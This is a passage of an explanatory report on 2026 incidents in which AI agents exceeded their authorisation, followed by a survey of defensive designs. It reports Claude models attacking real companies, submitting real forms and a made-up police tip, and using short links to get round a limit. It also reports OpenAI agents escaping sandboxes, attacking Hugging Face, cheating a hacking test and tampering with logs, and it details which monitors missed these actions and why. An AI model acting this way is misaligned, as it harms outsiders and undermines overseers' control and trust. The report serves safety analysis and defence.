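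| A note from the user that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model already accepted that it was. A notice forbidding access cut the more intrusive actions from 21% to 2%, even though it was only the digital equivalent of Kerr's "keep out" sign beside an open door. A clearer statement of the limit would therefore probably have prevented most of the harm Opus 4.7 did. The early version of Opus 4.6 similarly never questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission, and whenever it was asked, it said that the exercise gave it permission.

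### Permission to give up

The research model took more care than Mythos 5 to check whether the internet was real. Its tests gave mixed results. For instance, the security certificates were genuine, but some replies came implausibly fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. Like Mythos 5, it interpreted the evidence more conveniently during the run than separate copies did. It judged 31% of the observations to be signs of a real system, while the copies judged 66% of the same observations to be.

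In July, Anthropic was encouraged that this model stopped once it recognised a real company. The replays suggest that this was partly luck. In replays starting from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would be about 43% (1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). If its decisions were strongly linked from one stretch to the next, it might have carried on indefinitely. The model never stopped when researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real.

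A simple change to the instructions worked much better. Researchers told the model that if a fault made the task impossible, it could use a command to end the task without penalty, as long as it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns every time when the run was replayed from the point where its target had gone down. It gave up within ten turns 40% of the time when replayed from the later point where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, so a working command might have prevented that incident.

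Training also affects whether a model will accept failure. Anthropic made practice tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded the model only if it accepted this without trying to get round the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without because employees found it much more usable. It now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more of this kind of training averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released model averaged about 4.1.

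### How newer models behave

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents and ran other models through them from the start. In the hacking scenario, models could find the flag only by going outside the stated scope. Researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Separate scenarios about ordinary programming work tested whether models would try to leave a sandbox (a closed test environment) when they could not finish the task inside it.

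| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking scenario | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In July, Anthropic thought that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. The 82% for Mythos 5 counts against this, because the scenario did state the scope. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are much better than Mythos 5, but in the hacking scenario they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic warns against ranking the models too finely on these figures. The improvement is clearer in the sandbox test.

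The hacking figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the software running the scenario tried to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, its reasoning also correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. It is not wrong to attack a target known to be fake, but a model that often trains in simulations may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure, as Mythos 5 did on the real internet.

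### Which monitors would have noticed

Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the three incidents from the July report:

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking | Would have stopped the session | Would have stopped the session | Would have stopped the session |
| Auto mode | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 7% of actions |
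| A model that reviews transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident, but only because the model had written about the harm |

The hacking filters look best because the exercise itself triggered them. They would have ended each session while the model was still reading its instructions, long before it reached a real company. A filter like this cannot distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one, so Anthropic does not use it in such tests.

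Auto mode, which reviews actions without seeing the agent's explanations, was better at detecting where the exercise ended. In a few replays, Opus 4.7 usually dropped the attack on the real company after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Auto mode mostly missed the research model's attack, perhaps because it is instructed to allow intended capture-the-flag activity and this attack closely resembled the exercise.

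The monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards did read the agent's reasoning, and it found nothing wrong because Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect with the research model, because only the reasoning revealed the harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents, though probably with more false alarms.

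Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another monitor, which the company built after the incidents. When it detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to probe or escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that it reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. Detection is easier here than for auto mode in one respect, because any connection is a sign of trouble in a test that should have no internet access, whatever the model has inferred about the destination.

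### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case on 4 August. Its researchers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet but did not escape its sandbox, and the institute found no resulting harm.

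Liu and Gold reported for CNN that the model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. The institute also found models pressuring a person whose approval they needed for an action outside their task.

The researchers intended the model to be online, so a faulty connection cannot explain this case. Their permission to use the internet did not extend to deceiving people on it. The attempt to win over an approver also matters for designs that ask a person to approve each step, because they assume that the agent will present its request honestly and accept a refusal.

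### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident came to light before Anthropic's and prompted Anthropic to search its records. In July, OpenAI's models got round controls that isolated them from the internet, and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models were taking hacking tests with reduced safeguards. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

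Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. According to METR (2026), OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

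Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises what the agents did while working in separate sandboxes on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring software accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used a message board that nobody had approved. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents directly attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

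This was a clearer breach than the Claude incidents, because OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, whereas Claude reached the internet through a connection that someone had left open. The agents' escape was plainly unauthorised under Kerr's intended-function test, and it would count as authorised only under the most literal version of the view that controls define authorisation. It is also hard to argue that an agent that tampers with logs has misunderstood what the testers wanted.

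Anthropic ran its models through a simplified version of this incident and told them that an exploit unrelated to the task would not count. None of its released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding a model for cheating in training can make it more likely to cross clear limits elsewhere, although a simplified simulation cannot show why OpenAI's agents did so.

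### Forms, access tokens and short links

Milder cases, which are also harder to classify, appear in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Anthropic considers them much less serious than the hacking incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives details of several. In this table, the owner is whoever runs the system or tool in question, and the verdicts are inferences from the published details:

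| What Claude did | Allowed by the controls | Allowed by the rules | Wanted by the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on a university's server through a flaw | Only because of the flaw | No | No |
| Submitted a real government form when the task was to use a practice copy | Yes | No | No |
| Submitted a form despite an instruction to stop before the final step | Yes | No | No |
| Sent the police a made-up tip about a murder | Yes | The instructions did not cover it | No |
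| Took access tokens from a public map and used them to get data that normally costs money | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| Used an access token that a public dashboard gives every visitor, again to avoid a fee | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| Used short links to avoid a length limit in Anthropic's own tool | Yes | Unclear | No |

The university case is the easiest. Mythos Preview hit an error in a public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code, and exploited that flaw to finish its calculations. This resembles Morris's use of the mail program, because the university had let the public use the tool but not control its server.

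In the two form cases, the limits were clear and the models apparently crossed them by mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it pressed the button because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted the real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. A more exact definition of "authorised" would not have helped either model, since both were wrong about what was on the screen.

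Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip to police through a web form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample text, not trying to deceive anyone. Police software marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered the tip about ten weeks later.

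No reasonable person would need a written rule against inventing evidence in a murder case, so the lack of one does little to excuse the model. But officials differed in how they used the word "unauthorised". The police department said it had found no sign of unauthorised access to its systems, which was true in the sense that anybody may send a tip. The White House described Anthropic's cases as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", in a statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. On the same day, US officials said AI companies must notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models.

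It is unclear on any view whether Mythos 5 was authorised to access the paid data. In one case, a local government's map sent working access tokens to every visitor's browser, and the model used them to query the map's server directly. In the other, a state agency's dashboard gave every visitor a token, and the model used one to query the database without paying. Under the reasoning in *hiQ*, a system that gives every visitor a token may be open to everyone, which would make the fee only a condition of use. But the agencies presumably issued the tokens to display a map and a dashboard, and wanted people to pay for the data. As in Auernheimer's case, the answer depends on whether a string that the server gives out freely counts as a barrier to access.

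A similar problem arose inside Anthropic. Some of its tools for fetching web pages limit the length of an address to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. Several models used free link-shortening services to get under the limit. If nobody had told them the limit's purpose, it may have looked like an ordinary technical obstacle of the kind programmers routinely work around. Anthropic notes in an engineering article that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

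### Unclear limits and disregarded ones

The instructions in the Claude hacking incidents did not define the scope, but the relevant limit was still fairly clear. Permission to attack a fictional company does not extend to a real one that is unaware of the exercise. Mythos 5 stated nearly the right rule in its reasoning, then decided it did not apply. The models misjudged whether the company was real or had agreed to take part, and none of them stopped to ask when it had doubts.

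Clearer instructions would have helped with some models more than others. A plain prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 completely in the replays, and permission to give up would probably have stopped the research model before it attacked anyone. Mythos 5 is a harder case because reminders stopped working within a few turns and it often broke a stated scope in the simulations. OpenAI's agents broke through a working barrier, so better wording might have made little difference.

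The incidents in which the limit was unclear, such as those involving the paid map data and the short links, were among the least harmful. The worst harm came where a competent person would have known to stop or at least to ask. This comparison is biased, however, because Anthropic was searching mainly for serious breaches, most of which happened in hacking tests with safeguards turned off. Unclear permission may well cause a larger share of the problems in everyday office work, where nobody asks the agent to attack anything.

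## What designs that rely less on the distinction achieve and cost

Clearer instructions would probably not have stopped every agent in these incidents, so companies also need protection that works however an agent interprets its permissions. Some designs partly provide this by restricting how an agent can change records, what it can reach, where data can go, or how soon an action takes effect. All of them reduce the amount of work agents finish, slow it down, or take up programmers' time. A person also still has to make some judgement about permission, though it is often easier than deciding whether a particular action is authorised.

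### Approved procedures and divided duties

Accountants dealt with dishonest insiders long before computers existed. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), the computer scientist David Clark and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, turned accountants' methods into a model of computer security. They argued that military rules mainly keep secrets from people without clearance, whereas businesses mainly need to prevent fraud and error. Under their model, even authorised staff cannot change important records however they like:

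1. The firm decides which records need protection, such as the ledger and the list of payments.
2. People can change these records only by running approved procedures. Before a procedure comes into use, somebody has to certify that it always leaves correct records correct.
3. The system enforces a list of who may run which procedure on which records.
4. Somebody checks that this list divides sensitive tasks between people. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.
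5. Each procedure adds an entry to a log, so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened.
6. Anything that arrives from outside is unchecked input, which a procedure must either turn into a valid record or reject.

In a purchase, for example, different employees might approve the order, record the delivery and record the invoice. The payment procedure runs only if the three records agree, so a dishonest employee needs accomplices. In the small firm, this would stop the AI assistant from paying for paper that never arrived, whether it had misread something or believed a fraudster's email.

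Clark and Wilson relied on accounting practice and reported no experiment. Dividing a task requires extra staff and extra steps, and a firm with one bookkeeper and one director has few people to share it. Several AI agents could fill the roles cheaply, but copies of the same AI model may all accept the same forged delivery note, so they would be less independent than separate people. Under the Clark-Wilson model, the firm must also decide which duties conflict and whether a procedure is correct.

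### Passing capabilities in Capsicum

Fine-grained capabilities were long found mainly in research operating systems, but Capsicum brought part of the idea to FreeBSD, a widely used version of Unix. *A Taste of Capsicum*, the journal version of a 2010 paper by Watson and colleagues, describes how a program can give up its ambient authority:

1. The program starts with all the user's permissions and opens the files and connections it will need.
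2. It wraps each of them in a capability that allows only certain operations, such as reading but not writing. A capability made from another one can never allow more than the original.
3. It switches to "capability mode". From then on, neither it nor any program it starts can open a file by name, and none of them can switch back.
4. Other programs can still pass it capabilities, for example for everything in one folder.

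Capsicum's developers converted tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic and has a history of security flaws, by adding about ten lines of code. An attacker who takes over the converted program no longer gets free access to the user's files. The Chromium web browser needed only about 100 lines because its programmers had already divided it into isolated parts. Chromium's equivalent protection on Windows took 22,000 lines. Capsicum had no measurable effect on tcpdump's speed, and it slowed the compression program gzip by less than 5% on files of 512 kilobytes.

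The extra programming work is a bigger drawback. Dividing gzip into two parts added 409 lines, or 16% of its code. The new version at first seemed faster than the old one, but only because the developers had forgotten to pass the chosen compression level to the isolated part, which therefore used the wrong algorithm. Tcpdump needed to open files to look up network names, but tried to do so only after it had given up the right to open anything. *A Taste of Capsicum* calls the difficulty of programming the largest problem with Capsicum and similar systems.

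AI agents often have the same problem as tcpdump because they discover what they need partway through a task. The bookkeeper could give the assistant this week's invoices instead of the whole mailbox, but then some trusted person or program has to pick them out. The stranger's email might be included because it looks like an invoice. Even then, the assistant could not disclose the payment records, because it would have no capability for them. This design still requires a judgement about what to hand over. In Capsicum, programmers make that judgement in the program's own code, so an auditor has no separate policy to read.

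### Credentials that narrow and expire

OAuth tokens already have a scope and usually an expiry time. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a more detailed token that names one agent, one action and one resource, and sets a maximum number of calls. Software outside the model checks each request against the token. An agent may pass on its permission only if the helper's token meets these conditions, in which the marked letters refer to the helper:

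*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

The helper gets permission for the same action on the same resource as the agent above it. It gets at most as many calls and fewer further handovers, and its permission expires no later. The chain of helpers must end because the number of allowed handovers falls each time. But these conditions compare each helper only with the agent above it, so two helpers could each receive the full number of calls unless the software also adds their calls together. Without that check, a user who wants one item can end up with two.

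CapLease, a system described in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), limits repeated actions by recording each user confirmation with an expiry time and a fixed number of uses. If the agent asks again using the same confirmation, it gets the existing record and no extra uses, so one click on "approve" should not produce two payments. A separate component must first check that the action suits the task and complies with the organisation's policy.

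Such credentials limit how long a mistake lasts and how far it spreads, but the original permission may still be too broad. Zhou and Zhang point out that cryptography can stop helpers from widening a permission, but a model may have chosen its initial scope. Other designs in their survey never give the agent a reusable credential. In one, a custodian holds the credential and carries out only the operation that the user approved. The user must understand that operation well enough to approve it.

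### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

None of these credentials stops an outsider's text from influencing what an agent does with its permissions. CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), prevents such text from adding steps to the agent's plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes its main parts. A planning model turns the user's request into a complete plan, written as a short program, before it encounters any outside material. A quarantined model extracts information from emails and web pages but cannot change the plan. Ordinary software runs the plan and passes information between the steps.

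The software also labels data and keeps the labels attached as the data moves, which is a form of information flow control. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain the two usual kinds of label. One records whether the data came from a trusted source, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The other lists who may read the data. If *z* combines information from *x* and *y*, and *R* stands for the set of permitted readers, then:

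*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

Only people who may read both documents may read text that draws on the two. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read the other, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. Kolluri and colleagues use two rules, which they consider sufficient for most practical cases. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if trusted data led to the decision and supplied the important details. The second allows a message only if it meets the same condition or if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

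### The invoice request under CaMeL

When the bookkeeper asks for a summary of this week's invoices, the plan might be:

1. Fetch this week's emails.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the supplier, amount and due date from each invoice.
3. Put the results in a table.
4. Show the table to the bookkeeper.

The quarantined model reads the stranger's email at step 2. Even if the email completely fools it, it can return only a supplier, an amount and a date. The plan contains no step that looks up payments or sends mail, and the email cannot add one. The list of payments therefore stays private without anyone deciding whether the stranger's request was authorised.

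The stranger can still make the summary wrong, for instance by inventing an invoice for $900. Foerster and colleagues distinguish the steps that run from the values that pass between them, and CaMeL's separate planner protects only the steps. If the bookkeeper had asked the assistant to pay the invoices, the plan would include payments, and a forged email could supply the bank account. The labels can block that account number because anything from an email is untrusted. But they also block every honest supplier's account number until somebody decides which source of bank details to trust.

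The labels also cause trouble if the bookkeeper asks the assistant to send a report to whoever the accountant's latest email names as holiday cover. Because the address comes from an outside email, the report can go only to people already allowed to read it, and the replacement isn't one of them. The labels would also block a thief who had taken over the accountant's email account.

A plan made in advance cannot handle some requests. For example, "Do whatever the supplier's email asks" requires the agent to read the email before it can choose its steps. FIDES, a related design from Microsoft researchers, lets its planner read outside text when it has to. From then on, the software treats the planner's decisions as untrusted and restricts what the planner can do.

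### Task completion on AgentDojo

Researchers usually measure how much these designs reduce an agent's ability to finish tasks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases that pair a task with a prompt injection. Software checks whether the agent finished the task and whether the attack succeeded.

CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, according to figures cited in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026). *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL's published code through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while the paper's own design and Progent, which checks tool calls against written rules, each completed 59. The paper promotes a competitor to CaMeL, and the adapter may have put CaMeL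 at a disadvantage, so how much CaMeL reduces task completion probably depends a lot on the model and the set-up. CaMeL was also much slower than simpler defences in tests for *ToolFence* (2026), because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

*SPA* (2026) extends the idea to agents that keep material from one request to the next, where harmful text could take effect later. Its cost was high:

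| Design | Tasks completed without the protection | Tasks completed with it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 79.4% | 76.3% | 1.0% |
| SPA, single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| SPA, series of requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

These results come from different models and settings, so they can't be used to rank the designs. But they suggest that stopping the last few attacks can reduce an agent's usefulness far more than stopping most attacks does. One reason, according to *SPA*, is that many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside information.

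Kolluri and colleagues object to the usual comparison because a task counts as failed whenever the protection blocks a necessary action, while the unprotected agent can do anything without asking. A careful company would make an unprotected agent ask a person before each serious action, so the researchers counted those requests too. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the unprotected agent completed 24.3% of tasks without needing any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Across the tasks each completed, FIDES needed about 19 approvals and the unprotected agent needed 48.

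They then built Prudentia, which gives the planner the labels and rules so that it can choose steps that comply. It completed 59.1% of tasks with no approval. With a newer model, o4-mini, it completed slightly fewer tasks overall than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals. Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if a stranger has added an eleventh job and the user overlooks it, the approval covers that job too. The researchers assumed that people would catch every attack they were shown, which is optimistic given how seldom Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands.

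Protection can improve an agent's work. In a test with simulated websites, Prudentia did at least as well as an unprotected agent with every model, partly because hidden instructions could no longer distract it. But the tasks were only to post a comment or vote for a post, so the agent never had to base its plan on what a page said. In *Environment Steering* (2026), rules about where data may go raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7% and cut successful attacks by 23.7%, although they blocked some safe actions. On a harder test, the attackers' text was in the same documents as the information the agent needed, so no source was trustworthy and the system had to judge the content itself.

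Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agent's plan has to anticipate every window and pop-up that might appear, so plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could not add steps to the plan, but a misleading picture on the screen could sometimes make the agent take the wrong branch.

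### Forbidding combinations of actions

A firm can also let the agent choose its steps but forbid certain combinations within a session. In *Bounded Agents*, software outside the model records each type of action the agent takes and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair, such as reading confidential documents and sending mail outside the firm.

The paper proves that this works if every harmful outcome requires the agent to take both actions in at least one pair on the list. The software would refuse the second action because the record would already contain the first. The proof assumes that the list is complete and that the software handles requests one at a time. In 544 simulated attempts to steal data, the complete list stopped every attempt, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing.

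In the paper's AgentDojo tests, Xabier Muruaga imitated a model under an attacker's full control by inserting the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one. Attempts to send out data or money succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without protection, depending on the setting, and never succeeded with it. An additional check that each action suited the declared task reduced the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks that still worked, 14 used a harmful action of the same type as one the task needed, and the other four used a pair missing from the list.

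Completion of legitimate tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points if a simulated person could approve actions that required approval. Writing the list took little work because nine or fewer pairs, sometimes with a few longer sequences, were enough for each setting.

In the small firm, a ban on combining "view payments" with "send outside mail" would have protected the list of payments. It would also stop the assistant from looking up a payment and telling the supplier that the money is on its way. The ban applies in either order, so an assistant that had written to a supplier in the morning could not view payments later in the same session. The bookkeeper can lift the ban for a task before the session starts, but must judge whether the task needs both actions. The record of actions also resets with each session, so the assistant could still view payments in one session and send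 outside mail in the next.

### Networks closed by default

An even simpler design is to close the network, so that the agent cannot send data out or attack another company, whatever it has read or decided. Singh and Srinivasa tested a programming agent with the network closed on two small sets of tasks. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only six of eight harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in the other. All the failures were on tasks that required an upload.

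They then let a program outside the closed environment send requests to an approved service. The uploads worked again, but so did attacks that added a secret to an upload. Permission to contact a service does not cover everything an agent might send to it, or as they put it, "destination authorization is not payload authorization." A filter that looked for known secrets let every harmless upload through, but missed some secrets that the agent sent in a slightly different form. A stricter rule that accepted only one exact report stopped the attack, but also rejected a harmless change in formatting. A version that ignored formatting stopped the attack and accepted the harmless change, but this result comes from only four runs. The study used one model and few tasks, so it shows how such controls can fail but cannot establish how often they do.

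The small firm's mail server is also an approved route to the outside. Even if the firm closed every other connection, the list of payments could still leak by email. To prevent this, someone would have to specify which information may go to which people, which is close to what reader labels record.

### Drafts, delays and reversible actions

Some errors matter less if people can undo them. The assistant could save emails as drafts, move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, and schedule payments for the following day. The bookkeeper could then correct a mistake, whatever caused it. Clark and Wilson's log also helps, because people need to know what changed before they can reverse it.

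*Bounded Agents* takes reversibility into account in two ways. It limits how many irreversible actions an agent may take in a session, and it gives each action a score:

*I*(*a*) = *w*₁ × irreversibility + *w*₂ × extent of harm + *w*₃ × sensitivity of data

Each quantity is between 0 and 1, and its weight *w* sets its importance. If the score is above a threshold, a person has to approve the action. Suppose the firm weights irreversibility at 0.5, extent at 0.3 and sensitivity at 0.2, and sets the threshold at 0.4. An immediate payment with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 scores 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.59, so the bookkeeper has to approve it. If the bank holds the payment for a day, irreversibility might fall to 0.2. The score would then be 0.24, and the assistant could schedule the payment without approval.

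The delay helps only if somebody looks at the scheduled payments, and that person may become as careless as someone asked to approve every request. Suppliers also get paid later. Zhou and Zhang add that an approval may no longer be valid by the time a delayed action happens. If the bookkeeper approves an email on Monday and the recipient stops working for the supplier on Tuesday, the software should check again before sending it on Wednesday.

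It can also be hard to decide what counts as reversible. A recycling folder lets the firm restore a deleted file, but it doesn't help a customer who needed the file that afternoon. A draft that is harmless in a private mailbox may disclose a secret in a shared one. The firm therefore has to decide which effects it could undo and for whom.

### Anthropic's new rules for testing

Anthropic adopted several of these measures after its hacking incidents. On 31 August 2026 it said that it had mostly relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside organisations, and briefly its own, while it made changes. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow the same practices:

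- **A closed network.** By default, the test environment may connect only to the model itself, and somebody checks this before every test.
- **An attempted escape.** Before the real tests, the model tries to break out under close supervision and without internet access. Its instructions are to stop and report if it succeeds.
- **A solvable task.** The testers confirm that a solution exists, because agents often look for other targets when the intended one does not work.
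- **A stated scope.** The prompt lists the permitted targets, actions and connections. It gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").
- **A monitor.** A model or a set of rules compares the run with the stated scope, ends the run if the model goes outside it, and alerts a person.

The wording matters because Anthropic's original prompts made a false claim about the network. A model that finds a working connection despite such a claim has reason to doubt that anything it sees is real, whereas an instruction still applies. Checking that a task is solvable removes one reason for going out of scope, and permission to give up had already helped in the replays. Both measures take little effort. The stated scope, however, relies on the distinction as much as before, because it only puts the distinction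 in writing. The closed network limits the damage if the model ignores it.

Outside its tests, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to customer data and to the files that make up its models. Most of this work began before the incidents. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. When Anthropic searched recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox. It did find models exploiting faulty settings, but none compromised an outside system.

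The August practices still allowed internet access for tests that needed it, if Anthropic and the tester could reliably detect and stop a run that went out of scope. In October, after finding the milder incidents with web forms and access tokens, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It apparently concluded that a closed network was safer for the time being than judging each test separately.

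Adoption elsewhere seems limited. According to Surapani and colleagues, few documented agent deployments can reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

### The designs compared

| Design | Harm it limits | Usefulness lost | What somebody still has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved procedures and divided duties | Fraud and errors in important records | Extra staff and steps | Which procedures are correct and which duties conflict |
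| Capability passing (Capsicum) | Use of anything nobody handed over | Little speed, but much programming work | What to hand over |
| Narrow, expiring credentials | Reuse and spread of a permission | More requests for new credentials | The original scope |
| Plans made in advance, with labelled data (CaMeL and SPA) | Prompt injection that adds steps or sends out data | From 7 to 27 percentage points of completed tasks | Which sources to trust and who may read what |
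| Forbidden combinations | Harm that requires two or more permitted actions | 9 to 14 percentage points of completed tasks | A complete list of combinations |
| Closed network | Attacks on outsiders and disclosure to them | Every task that needs a connection | Exceptions, and what may pass through them |
| Drafts, delays and reversible actions | Lasting effects of any mistake that someone notices in time | Time | What people can really undo |
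| Stated scope and permission to stop | Mistakes about unclear limits | Some tasks that the agent gives up too early | The scope itself |

### Whether anyone still has to draw the line

These designs can stop some attacks without anyone having to classify them. CaMeL ignores the stranger's request for payment records just as it would ignore a joke or a recipe in the same email. A closed network would have kept Claude away from the real companies, even though the models had reasoned that those companies were part of the exercise. In both cases, the protection does not depend on the agent correctly judging what it may do.

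These designs still depend on somebody deciding that email is an untrusted source, or that a particular test needs no internet access. Zhou and Zhang list what each kind of control relies on, including accurate labels, correctly chosen scopes and reliable rules for releasing data. Every design in their list needs at least one such input. Critics who say that a limit on consequences only moves the line are therefore right about these systems as well.

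The decisions that remain are often easier, because people can make them in advance and for whole categories. But a mistake in a label or a list affects every task that relies on it, whereas a mistaken approval usually affects one action. In *Bounded Agents*, one missing pair let through two-fifths of the attempted thefts.

The designs also differ in what they assume can be trusted. Kolluri and colleagues state that CaMeL and FIDES assume the user, planning model and tools are trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable when the danger comes from a stranger's email. CaMeL and FIDES offer little protection, however, against a planner like Mythos 5, which itself chose a harmful action while pursuing its assigned task. Forbidden combinations and closed networks still work in that case because they restrict the model's actions regardless of why it chose them. But they do not distinguish good permitted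 actions from bad ones, so an assistant allowed to pay suppliers can still pay the wrong one.
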